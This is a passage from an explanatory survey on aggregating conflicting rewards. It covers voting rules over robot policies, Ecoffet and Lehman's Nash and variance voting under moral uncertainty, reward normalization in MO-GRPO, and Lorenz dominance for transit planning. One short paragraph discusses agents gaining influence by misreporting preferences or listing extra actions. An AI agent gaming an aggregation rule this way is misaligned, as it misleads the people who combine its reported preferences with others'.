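The copies help A because they fill the polytope with mixes that A likes. A mix that gives A a given number of parcels then beats fewer of the alternatives, so A appears to be doing badly and the rule compensates it. The copies don't affect the Borda count here, but only because the two ranks add up to 1 for every mix, so all mixes tie with or without the copies.

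With all six policies available, copying affects both rules.

| Policies the controller can mix | Max-quantile | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| All six | (6.2, 6.3) | (6.4, 6.2) |
| All except P6 | (6.2, 6.4) | (6.6, 6.0) |
| All six, with P1 listed twice | (7.0, 5.7) | (7.3, 5.4) |

Every choice in the table is a mix of P2 and P4. Adding a second copy of P1 gives A almost one more parcel, even though neither rule ever uses P1. Removing P6 no longer produces a five-way tie, because the controller can randomize, but it still changes the Borda count's choice.

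Agents could also exploit this. Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule of this type can prevent agents from gaining by misreporting their preferences. They argue that cheating would be difficult if the system infers rewards from behavior, since an agent would have to act against its own interests in just the right way, but an agent can list an extra action without acting against its interests.

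### Which alternatives should count

One fix is to give each option a size that doesn't grow when someone describes the option in more detail. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, the philosopher explains how to define the Borda count this way. For example, drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with the left hand at 3pm. Splitting an option then divides its size among the parts, whereas splitting an action in the occupancy polytope adds a dimension.

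Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply a similar idea to language models. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other, so near-duplicates split their weight. In their test, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated people with different tastes. After they added near-duplicates, the standard method gave its highest average reward to descriptions about art instead of romance. The weighted method's rewards barely changed. But the weighted method requires a measure of distance between responses, so someone has to decide which differences count.

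For the robots, a designer could measure areas among the possible return vectors instead of volumes in the occupancy polytope. A copy of P1 would then have no effect, because it adds no new return vector, and changing the units would still leave every rank the same. The max-quantile rule would choose about (6.7, 5.9) instead of the earlier (6.2, 6.3), although the robots, their rewards and the six policies are the same. The results differ because the two calculations weight alternatives equally over different spaces.

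Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make this choice explicit. They use the proportional veto core to select a statement that a divided group can accept from the endless number a language model can write. In their version, a probability distribution over statements determines how large a set of preferred statements a coalition needs to block another. If half of the voters prefer one statement and half prefer another, the statement with slightly more probability wins, and shifting a little probability to the other reverses the result even if no voter's preferences change.

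In tests with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements on each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. They measured how far the chosen statement was from the veto core of the full group. A rule designed to find the core came closest, and the Borda count was second on every topic. On abortion, the average distances were 0.0008 for that rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0865 for plurality, which did worse than picking a statement at random. This supports the Borda count as a simple way to find compromises, as long as the voters accept the distribution, which here gives each of the 100 statements equal weight.

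Chooi and colleagues argue that equal weights are not always appropriate when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one voter likes only 1. These two options have no volume, so a volume-based Borda count may choose something that nobody wants. Chooi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to options that voters value highly. One way is to scale each voter's utilities to add up to 1, then weight each option by its average utility across voters. These weights depend on a sum of normalized utilities, so the rule compares utilities across voters before it calculates any ranks.

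## Agents under moral uncertainty: voting and normalized rewards

Normalized rewards can also decide an outcome without ranks. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried this on an agent whose conflicting rewards come from moral theories instead of from people or other robots. For example, the designer of a self-driving car may be unsure whether to follow utilitarianism, which aims at the most well-being for everyone, or a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules such as "do not lie". Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, which is the designer's probability that the theory is correct. The credences add up to 1, but they don't make the theories' reward units comparable.

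The car has to act, so a Pareto set is not enough. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that MORL finds the efficient trade-offs but doesn't determine which one to deploy. In their main test case, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can pull a switch that diverts it toward one person.

| | Pull the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

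If X is more than 1, neither option dominates the other. The simplest way to choose is to multiply each theory's reward by the agent's credence in that theory and add the results. With five people on the track, the agent then pulls the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Changing deontology's reward for pulling the switch from −1 to −10 would raise that threshold to 71%, even though the choices deontology recommends would stay the same. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and confirmed that the scale of the rewards changes the outcome.

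### Proportional say

They propose instead that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards, a principle they call proportional say. In the formal version, every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up the budget at the same rate for every theory. The program then multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's credence.

Multiplying the budgets instead would make the result depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose that a vote of size *v* uses *v*² of a theory's budget, and that utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%. Budgets of 0.6 and 0.4 allow votes of 0.77 and 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into two versions that agree about this case, each with 20% credence, their votes add up to 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 and deontology wins.

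An agent could also give theories proportional influence by picking one at random, with probability equal to its credence, and acting on it. But if it did this at every step, it would eventually do something disastrous that only a theory with a credence of 0.1% supports.

### Nash voting and variance voting

In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory. At every step, each network casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. Votes use up each network's voting budget, which has to last for the whole episode. Each network learns to maximize its own theory's total reward against the others, so the goal of training is a Nash equilibrium.

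Variance voting removes the strategy by computing the votes from each theory's action values. Here Q*ᵢ(s,a)* is the return that theory *i* expects if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows the compromise policy afterwards. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ C*ᵢ* · (Q*ᵢ(s,a)* − μ*ᵢ(s)*) / √(σ*ᵢ*² + ε)

where C*ᵢ* is the credence and μ*ᵢ(s)* is the average of Q*ᵢ* over the actions available in *s*. The variance σ*ᵢ*² measures how widely the action values spread around that average, and the program averages it over all the situations the agent encounters. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero if a theory is always indifferent. A positive affine transformation of a theory's rewards changes nothing, apart from the negligible effect of ε.

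Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from Nash voting by requiring each theory's votes to be a positive affine transformation of its action values. If each vote uses budget in proportion to its square and the sequence of situations is fixed, centering the votes on the average uses the least budget, and using the whole budget then sets their scale to 1/σ*ᵢ*.

Ordinary Q-learning gives the wrong action values here. Its update uses the maximum of Q*ᵢ(s′,a′)* over the next actions, which assumes that theory *i* will control the next step, although another theory may outvote it. Variance-SARSA, the corrected algorithm, uses the value of the action that the vote actually selects:

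Q*ᵢ(s,a)* ← W*ᵢ(s,a,s′)* + γ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ(s′,a′)*

Here W*ᵢ* is the immediate reward, γ*ᵢ* the discount factor and *a′* the selected action. The arrow means that training moves the estimate toward the target.

### The trolley experiments

The agents moved around a small grid, and X varied from 1 to 10 between episodes. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once and mapped its choices for 300 credences and 300 values of X. Where training was unstable, they picked the map that looked most representative, so the results are qualitative.

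**Classic trolley problem.** Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, even when far more was at stake for the other theory. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. Each network had only one decision, so it put all its votes on the action its theory rated highest. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the value of X in the second was unknown, the networks sometimes saved votes for the second problem, and the first choice began to depend on the stakes.

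Under variance voting, the agent pulled the switch more readily as X rose. A simplified version with a single decision shows why. Variance voting averages the spread of utilitarianism's values over all values of X, so utilitarianism's vote is weaker than usual when X is small and stronger when X is large. The agent pulls the switch at X = 2 if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84%, and at X = 10 if that credence is above 37%. If X were always 5, the averaging would have no effect and the theory with the higher credence would win, as in Nash voting.

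In the double trolley problem, the agent could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and the switch now diverted the trolley toward two people.

| | Push the man | Pull the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence, and apart from minor artifacts it never pulled the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "No Compromise". The agent did sometimes pull the switch when the networks were trained without information about which theory they would face, so part of the problem is that each network can predict its opponent too well.

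Under variance voting, the agent chose the switch when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. In the simplified version, it chooses the switch at X = 5 for credences in utilitarianism between about 31% and 80%, and at X = 10 for credences between 14% and 80%. But once the spreads stop changing, variance voting is a weighted sum, so an agent using it can never choose a compromise like the robots' P3.

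In the guard trolley problem, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Lying without pushing is bad under deontology and has no benefit under utilitarianism, but agents trained with ordinary Q-learning often did it. Utilitarianism's values for lying were calculated as if the push would follow, but deontology then won the vote on whether to push. Variance-SARSA and Nash voting rarely made this mistake, and when they did, it was because of unstable training.

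In the last experiment, the doomsday trolley problem, the agent could also trigger a disaster worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Although neither theory ever favored the disaster, adding it made the agent do nothing under variance voting in many cases where it had previously pulled the switch, because the option increased the spread of utilitarianism's values far more than deontology's. In the simplified version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to pull the switch at X = 5 rises from 57% to 89%. The added option did not affect Nash voting.

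### Adding an option that nobody chooses

The same thing happens to the robots. Suppose a seventh joint policy, P7, returns (−10,10) because A destroys ten parcels while B cleans ten rooms. P5 dominates P7.

Relative utilitarianism uses range normalization. P7 doubles A's range from 10 to 20, as a policy with returns (20,0) would, so each parcel counts half as much. Variance normalization subtracts each robot's average return and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Adding P7 to the other six policies changes the averages from 5.50 parcels and 5.67 rooms to 3.29 and 6.29, and the standard deviations from 3.40 and 3.30 to 6.27 and 3.41. P2's variance score therefore falls from (9 − 5.50)/3.40 + (4 − 5.67)/3.30 = 0.52 to (9 − 3.29)/6.27 + (4 − 6.29)/3.41 = 0.24.

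| Policy | Range, six policies | Range, seven policies | Variance, six policies | Variance, seven policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (10,0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.77 |
| P2 (9,4) | **1.30** | 1.35 | **0.52** | 0.24 |
| P3 (6,6) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| P4 (3,9) | 1.20 | **1.55** | 0.28 | **0.75** |
| P5 (0,10) | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.30 | 0.57 |
| P6 (5,5) | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
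| P7 (−10,10) | – | 1.00 | – | −1.03 |

Adding a policy that is terrible for A makes both methods switch from P2 to P4, so A loses six parcels even though neither method selects the added policy.

Removing dominated policies before scaling would restore P2. The index in *Quantifying Inefficiency* also excludes them from scaling, because it normalizes over the Pareto front instead of every alternative. But if P7 returned 11 rooms, it would be on the front and both methods would select P4 again. Ecoffet and Lehman make a similar point about the doomsday option, which would have to stay in the vote if a third theory favored it, even one with a tiny credence.

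### When the scale depends on the policy

Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy. The agent's policy depends on the spreads, but the spreads depend on the situations that policy leads to. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, two theories with equal credences disagree about the first action, and each has 100 units at stake. If the agent takes the action theory 2 favors, it reaches a situation where theory 2 has more at stake than theory 1. The average variances are then 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2, so theory 1's votes become slightly stronger and the agent switches to the other action. The same then happens with the theories' roles reversed, and the agent switches back. A policy that takes each action half the time would be stable, but Variance-SARSA always picks a single action. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest a policy gradient version that they expect to converge.

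The spreads converged in the experiments. Variance voting was unstable in only one case, where it oscillated around an equilibrium. Nash voting was less stable, and it may have had no equilibrium with two double trolley problems in a row.

Scaling each decision separately would avoid this feedback but causes other problems. With only two options, every such method picks the one preferred by theories with more total credence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that the choices can then form a cycle, as in majority voting. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives a case where the result is worse according to every theory. An agent with equal credence in two theories expects to hear an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5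 according to the theory the argument supports and 1 according to the other, while the second is worth 4 according to both. Scaling by range or variance selects the first option whichever theory the argument supports. Before the argument is heard, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to each theory, although always choosing the second option would be worth 4.

Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over both possible decisions, which selects the second option. Gustafsson objects that the choice then depends partly on options the agent can no longer reach. That dependence seems a smaller fault than following a plan that is worse according to every theory.

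### Normalization as a fair convention

Supporters of normalization don't have to claim that it measures how much is really at stake. *Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes three aims: to discover how theories compare, to give them fair influence whatever the true comparison is, and to reach a decision when no true comparison exists. The second and third aims require only a convention that treats the theories evenly.

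The article argues that variance is the best such convention. It represents a theory as a point with one coordinate per option, and measures the theory's influence by the point's distance from the nearest theory that is indifferent between all options. Equal influence means equal variance if this is the ordinary straight-line distance, and equal range if distance depends only on the largest difference in any coordinate. A second argument, based on how much a small increase in a theory's credence improves the decision by that theory's own standards, also leads to variance.

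The article's main objection to range normalization concerns theories that put almost every option into one of two categories. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalization makes a lie under the second theory as bad as the ten billion lives of agony under the first. It therefore implies that the person should not lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

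Peitler and Schlag prefer range because of the options it ignores. Their condition lets a designer drop an option if, for every agent separately, some mix of the remaining options is exactly as good. A designer can drop P6 but not P7, because no mix of the other policies is as bad for A as losing ten parcels. On their view, P7 is relevant because it shows that the difference between nine parcels and three is small compared with what A could lose.

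*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that normalization also stops an agent from gaining influence by reporting larger numbers.

### Normalization as an unargued comparison

Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both objected that equalizing the range is an arbitrary choice. Sen observed that one could equally well set the worst option to 0 and make each party's utilities add up to 1, which equalizes the distance from the worst option to the average. Sepielli suggested equalizing the distance from the average to the best option. The table shows how many parcels a room is worth under each method and the resulting choice. The last column shows the results when a policy with returns (0,6), instead of P7, is added to the original six.

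| What the method equalizes | Six policies | With (−10,10) | With (0,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00, P2 | 2.00, P4 | 1.00, P2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.03, P2 | 1.84, P4 | 1.21, P4 |
| Worst to average | 0.97, P2 | 2.11, P4 | 0.83, P2 |
| Average to best | 1.04, P2 | 1.81, P4 | 1.23, P4 |

The methods agree on the original six policies only because the two robots' returns have similar distributions. Adding the policy (0,6), which P3 and P5 both dominate, splits the methods evenly. Peitler and Schlag's condition lets a designer ignore this policy, but it still affects variance normalization.

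All four methods are unit comparisons, since each fixes an exchange rate between parcels and rooms. Fairness can justify using one of them as a tie-breaking convention between people with equal claims, but it does not show that the exchange rate is right. The fairness argument is also weaker for moral theories, because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly.

Normalization can even override an existing common unit. Peitler and Schlag compare two pricing policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay. Separate prices for students and adults give the students a surplus of $10,000 and the adults $61,250. A single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, a larger total. But as shares of what each group would gain if the product were free, the students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 while the adults rise only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are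 equally large, normalization therefore favors separate prices. Peitler and Schlag defend this because the adults do not compensate the students. That is a reasonable argument about distribution, but normalization discards information about how much money each group gains or loses.

### Later work on moral theories and learned rewards

Szabo, Such and colleagues (*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, 2023) address the danger that a theory with low credence dominates the decision because it assigns extreme values. They replace the credence-weighted average with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values. These rules limit any one theory's influence, but they still need a common scale because they compare values across theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) instead studies how an agent's circumstances should shape its credences.

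Researchers have since used variance scaling to train language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With several reward functions, it adds each answer's scores before comparing answers, so the reward that varies most dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) centers each reward and divides it by its standard deviation within the group before adding. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the training signal.

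They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it answered entirely in simple English. With separate scaling, the scores were 0.69 and 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. It preferred the GRPO model's translations 35.6% of the time and those from separate scaling 68.8% of the time. The judge provided an outside test of the balance between the two rewards, but no such test is available when the rewards belong to agents who want different things.

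*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) addresses a problem related to the convergence problem. Reward averages and spreads change quickly early in training, which makes the policy oscillate, so its method estimates them once and then freezes them. This stabilizes training, but the resulting scale reflects an earlier policy. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on vehicle route planning, warns that dividing by the spread can distort training if the designer chose the reward scales to express priorities.

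### Scaling the rewards of several agents

Scaling rewards does not always involve comparing agents. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), each agent standardizes its own returns to make its learning more stable. A program compares agents when it adds or ranks their scaled numbers.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) makes that comparison explicitly. It studies agents with unequal roles, where one agent can receive less for exploiting its partner than the partner receives when exploited. Methods that reduce differences in raw reward can then encourage the agent with the lower reward to defect. The paper proposes placing each agent's reward within its own range between cooperation and defection before comparing the agents.

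*FairDICE* (2025) learns from recorded data, scales each objective's rewards from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest in the data, and then maximizes Nash welfare. Because the lowest recorded reward becomes zero, adding one record with a very low reward for a single objective could change which policy counts as fair.

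## Lorenz dominance in transport planning

Lorenz dominance compares agents, as normalization does, but it only removes policies from the Pareto front and leaves the final choice to someone else, while normalization picks a single policy. Michailidis and colleagues use Lorenz dominance to plan public transport. Their program draws a transport line on a map of Xi'an or Amsterdam. They group the city's neighborhoods by house price, and each entry in the return vector is the percentage of one group's travel demand that the line meets. With ten groups, the Pareto front is large and hard to learn, and it can include lines that serve one group but meet almost none of the others' demand.

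### Transfers and running totals

The criterion builds on the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, which holds that an outcome becomes fairer when part of a better-off agent's return moves to a worse-off agent without loss. If *vᵢ* is larger than *vⱼ*, the transfer subtracts ε from *vᵢ* and adds it to *vⱼ*, where ε is at most the gap *vᵢ* − *vⱼ*. In an example from Perny and colleagues, a transfer of 4 turns (14,6) into (10,10). A transfer of exactly 8 would only swap the two returns, and a larger one would widen the gap. In *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss (2010) notes that leximin satisfies the principle, while the plain sum does not change under such transfers.

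The Lorenz vector of an outcome lists running totals of its returns, starting from the worst-off agent:

L(*v*) = (*v*₍₁₎, *v*₍₁₎ + *v*₍₂₎, …, *v*₍₁₎ + … + *v*₍ₙ₎)

Here *v*₍₁₎ is the lowest return, *v*₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. For two agents, the Lorenz vector consists of the lower return and the total.

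| Policy | Returns | Sorted returns | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (10,0) | (0,10) | (0,10) |
| P2 | (9,4) | (4,9) | **(4,13)** |
| P3 | (6,6) | (6,6) | **(6,12)** |
| P4 | (3,9) | (3,9) | (3,12) |
| P5 | (0,10) | (0,10) | (0,10) |
| P6 | (5,5) | (5,5) | (5,10) |

Only P2 and P3 remain. P2 has the largest total and P3 the highest minimum, so the designer must choose between maximizing the total and maximizing the minimum. If the controller may randomize, the Lorenz front is the stretch of the Pareto front from P2 to about (6.3, 6.3), where the two returns are equal.

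Perny and colleagues cite a 1976 theorem by K. M. Chong that whenever one outcome Lorenz-dominates another, some sequence of transfers and Pareto improvements leads from the worse outcome to the better one. For example, moving three units from B to A turns P4 into P3. Moving one unit from A to B turns P1 into (9,1), and three more clean rooms then give P2. Lorenz dominance therefore adds only the transfer principle to Pareto dominance, along with whatever follows from combining the two.

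Transfers eliminate especially many vectors when every outcome has the same total, so only (3,4) and (4,3) remain in the chain of three decisions. A longer chain would still leave just two.

### Relaxing the criterion with λ

Some planners may find this too strict. Michailidis and colleagues let them choose a number λ between 0 and 1. If σ(*v*) is the list of returns sorted from lowest to highest, *v* λ-Lorenz-dominates *v′* when

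λσ(*v*) + (1 − λ)L(*v*)

A return vector *v* λ-Lorenz-dominates *v′* if λ times its sorted returns plus (1 − λ) times their cumulative sums Pareto-dominates the same expression for *v′*. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Lorenz dominance, while λ = 1 compares the sorted returns directly, without adding them up. With λ = 1, P2 dominates P4, because (4,9) Pareto-dominates (3,9), and P3 dominates P6. P1, P2, P3 and P5 remain undominated.

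Their main theorem is that the fronts are nested. Raising λ can add outcomes to the front but never removes any, and every front contains the Lorenz front and lies inside the Pareto front. The proof has three parts:

1. A Pareto improvement never lowers a sorted return or a running total, so Pareto dominance implies λ-Lorenz dominance for every λ.
2. Dominance at any λ implies Lorenz dominance. Suppose *v* dominates *v′* at some λ but has a lower running total somewhere. At the first position where this happens, *v* must also have the lower sorted return. Any weighted average of the two numbers is then lower for *v*, which contradicts the assumption.
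3. If *v* dominates *v′* at some λ, it also dominates at any smaller value. The expression for the smaller value is a weighted average of the expression for the larger one and the Lorenz vector, and *v* is at least as good on both.

Even at λ = 1, the front can be smaller than the Pareto front, as the loss of P4 shows. Adjusting λ more finely also doesn't always give finer control. For two agents, the second number compared is the higher return plus (1 − λ) times the lower one. P2 scores 9 + 4(1 − λ) and P1 scores 10, so P2 dominates P1 whenever λ is 0.75 or less. The robots' front therefore has two policies when λ is at most 0.75 and four when it is higher.

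### Lorenz Conditioned Networks

To learn this front, Michailidis and colleagues adapted Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which train one neural network to reach whatever return vector a user requests. Their version, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), learns from stored episodes in the same way but differs in which episodes it keeps. The memory holds only 50 to 100 of them, and the program ranks them as follows:

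1. It rescales each group's returns to run from 0 to 1 across the memory.
2. It measures each episode's distance to the nearest stored episode that no other one Lorenz-dominates. PCN uses the nearest Pareto-undominated episode instead.
3. If an episode is too similar to others, the program adds a constant to its distance and doubles the result, which keeps the memory varied.
4. When better episodes arrive, they replace those with the highest scores.

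Like relative utilitarianism, the first step treats one group's range as equal to another's, whatever exchange rate the dominance check uses.

This method has two weaknesses. The undominated episodes change as the program improves, so the network's training targets keep shifting. Some undominated episodes are also very unequal, and the program keeps other unequal episodes because they are close to these. Two variants instead measure every distance from a single reference point. LCN-Redist takes the episode with the largest total and divides that total equally among the groups. LCN-Mean takes the average of all the episodes on the Lorenz front.

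If the memory held the robots' six policies, LCN-Redist would use the point (6.5, 6.5), half of P2's total for each robot. Ignoring the similarity penalty, P3 is closest to this point, at a distance of 0.7. P6 is the next closest at 2.1, compared with 3.5 for P2, even though P6 is the only Pareto-dominated policy. Equality can therefore count for more than efficiency when LCN-Redist selects policies to keep in memory. LCN-Mean would use (7.5, 5), which is 1.8 from both P2 and P3 and 2.5 from P6.

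### Results in Xi'an and Amsterdam

The program starts each line at a fixed cell of a grid and extends it at each step to one of the eight neighboring cells. The Xi'an grid has 841 cells and lines of 20 steps, and its demand figures come from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month. The Amsterdam grid has 1,645 smaller cells and lines of 10 steps. No phone data were available for Amsterdam, so Michailidis and colleagues estimated demand from a general law of human mobility, using population density and distance.

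They divided each city into two to ten groups and trained every algorithm for at most 30,000 steps, with five runs each. Besides hypervolume and expected utility, they measured Sen welfare, which is the total return multiplied by one minus the Gini index of inequality. The table gives normalized scores for Xi'an, with higher scores being better.

| Groups | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Expected utility, PCN | Expected utility, LCN | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN |
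|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.89** | 0.86 | **0.96** | 0.95 | 0.87 | **0.93** |
| 3 | **0.93** | 0.71 | **0.97** | 0.89 | 0.78 | **0.91** |
| 4 | **0.83** | 0.54 | **0.94** | 0.79 | 0.67 | **0.86** |
| 5 | 0.63 | **0.71** | 0.86 | **0.91** | 0.71 | **0.91** |
| 6 | 0.56 | **0.67** | **0.83** | 0.80 | 0.64 | **0.87** |
| 7 | 0.17 | **0.55** | **0.57** | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.79** |
| 8 | 0.07 | **0.60** | 0.55 | **0.74** | 0.46 | **0.77** |
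| 9 | 0.02 | **0.29** | 0.39 | **0.42** | 0.45 | **0.62** |
| 10 | 0.00 | **0.46** | 0.27 | **0.38** | 0.43 | **0.81** |

LCN's lead in Sen welfare is partly due to the choice of measure. Any Lorenz improvement raises Sen welfare, so the available policy with the highest score is always on the Lorenz front. The lead confirms that LCN finds policies on that front, but a planner who doubts Lorenz dominance as a criterion would also doubt Sen welfare.

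The hypervolume results are more surprising, because hypervolume measures coverage of the Pareto front, which PCN is designed to achieve and LCN is not. PCN scores higher with up to four groups, but its score drops sharply beyond that. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of Pareto-undominated episodes. When nearly every episode is undominated, a filter based on Pareto dominance discards almost nothing. A stricter criterion still separates good episodes from bad ones, and the network learns more even about trade-offs that the criterion does not select for.

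The methods also differ in how many policies they give a planner. In Xi'an, PCN produced fewer than ten policies for up to three groups but more than sixty for ten groups. LCN and LCN-Mean produced fewer than ten throughout. LCN-Redist produced few policies for up to six groups, then approached PCN's numbers.

Amsterdam was harder for every method. With five or more groups, they all had a hypervolume of zero, probably because a ten-step line seldom reaches every group, and a return vector containing a zero covers no volume if the reference point is also zero. LCN had lower expected utility than PCN for every number of groups from two to seven, and the gap was widest with four, at 0.21 against 0.75. GPI-LS, which learns from weighted sums, had the highest expected utility with four groups, at 0.92. It did poorly in Xi'an, but its original experiments on larger problems ran for over 200,000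 steps.

The reference points improved some measures and worsened others. With ten groups, LCN-Redist had an expected utility of 0.92 in both cities, compared with PCN's 0.27 in Xi'an and 0.32 in Amsterdam, but its Sen welfare in Amsterdam was below PCN's for four to seven groups. LCN-Mean, by contrast, had a Sen welfare of 0.82 for ten groups in Amsterdam, compared with 0.62 for LCN and 0.22 for PCN, but its expected utility in Xi'an was the lowest of the four methods at 0.22.

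### Unequal outcomes on a Lorenz front

Lorenz dominance can fail to rule out very unequal outcomes. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8,0) and (3,4), whose Lorenz vectors are (0,8) and (3,7). Neither dominates the other, because the unequal outcome has a slightly larger total. Likewise, if P1 delivered 14 parcels instead of 10, it would rejoin the robots' Lorenz front while B still cleaned nothing. The "fairness guarantees" in the paper's title rule out a policy only if another available policy is at least as good on every running total and better on one, so they do not ensure that every group gets something.

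The front can also be enormous. Perny and colleagues modify their chain of decisions so that B loses two units for each unit A gains. In a small version, the returns are (0,24), (1,22), (2,20) and (3,18). Their Lorenz vectors are (0,24), (1,23), (2,22) and (3,21), so none dominates another and all four stay on the front. The number of returns on the front doubles with every additional decision. The transfer principle applies only when the total stays the same, and here half of what B gives up is lost.

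Approximation is a good remedy, at least for two agents. In a version of this chain with over 500 million outcomes, Perny and colleagues needed four outcomes to represent the Lorenz front at a tolerance of 5%, compared with 15 for the Pareto front. Approximating the Lorenz front directly is also faster than finding the Pareto front and then filtering it, taking 4.8 seconds instead of 169.4 on random problems with three objectives and a 10% tolerance.

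### Comparing levels and gains

The criterion needs no weights from the designer, but it relies on several comparisons. Swapping two agents' returns leaves the Lorenz vector unchanged, so the agents must be interchangeable, which Endriss calls anonymity. We also have to compare levels to sort the returns and gains to add them. For the robots, this means a parcel counts the same as a room. The table shows what happens when B's programmer changes the number of points per room.

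| Points per room | Survivors at λ = 1 | Survivors at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | P1, P2, P3 | P2, P3 |
| 1 | P1, P2, P3, P5 | P2, P3 |
| 2 | P2, P3, P4, P5 | P2, P3, P4 |
| 10 | P2, P3, P4, P5 | P2, P3, P4, P5 |

Doubling B's points brings P4 back into the Lorenz front, because its total rises from 12 to 21, the highest of the six. At ten points per room, P5 also returns. P2 and P3 stay in the front in every row, so the designer's uncertainty about the unit affects the Lorenz front less than it affects the choice by sum, which changed from P2 to P4 to P5.

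Setting λ = 1 only requires comparing the agents' levels of return, because it sorts the returns without adding them. Applying the same increasing function to both agents' returns therefore doesn't change which outcomes dominate. Any lower λ also requires comparing the agents' gains. Michailidis and colleagues present λ as a preference for more or less fairness, but it also determines how much a planner has to know.

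### Whether a percentage is a common unit

A percentage of travel demand is a much better candidate for a common unit than points per room, because no programmer chooses its scale. If the phone data missed half of one group's trips at random, both the group's total demand and the demand the line meets would halve, so the percentage would stay the same. Its endpoints are fixed at 0% and 100%, so unlike range normalization, it does not depend on which other lines are available.

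A common unit must still suit the purpose. Caradonna and Raines conclude that when several common units are possible, choosing among them takes further economic or normative considerations. One such consideration is how many trips a percentage point represents. Suppose the expensive neighborhoods generate 100,000 trips a day and the cheap ones 20,000. A point then represents 1,000 trips in the first group and 200 in the second. If the expensive neighborhoods are better served, moving one point from them to the cheap ones counts as a transfer without loss, although the line now serves 800 fewer trips. A planner who thinks each group has an equal claim to a working network might accept this, but one who counts each traveler equally would choose differently.

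Comparisons of levels are easier to defend. Most people would probably agree that a group with 20% of its demand met is worse served than one with 60%, even if they disagreed about how much a percentage point is worth. A planner in this position could use λ = 1, but would get a longer list.

But even the levels depend on demand being a good measure of need. Phone data record the trips people make, so a neighborhood with poor transport may show little demand because traveling there is difficult. Amsterdam's estimates avoid this problem only by leaving out direct evidence of how much each group travels. In *Public Transport Network Design for Equality of Accessibility*, Wang, Araldo and Chau aim for equal access to the places a network can reach, whether or not people already make those trips. The benefit of a line also depends on how people respond to it. In *Inequality in Congestion Games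 with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) model commuters who adapt their routes at different speeds because they have unequal access to information and resources, and find that these differences are a source of inequality.

The assumption that groups are interchangeable is the hardest to justify for a planner who cares about poverty. Serving 60% of poor residents' demand and 20% of rich residents' demand gives the same Lorenz vector as the reverse. Transport researchers call this equal treatment horizontal equity, and they call giving priority to those in greater need vertical equity. The economics paper *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) cites earlier work on extending Lorenz dominance to people whose needs differ.

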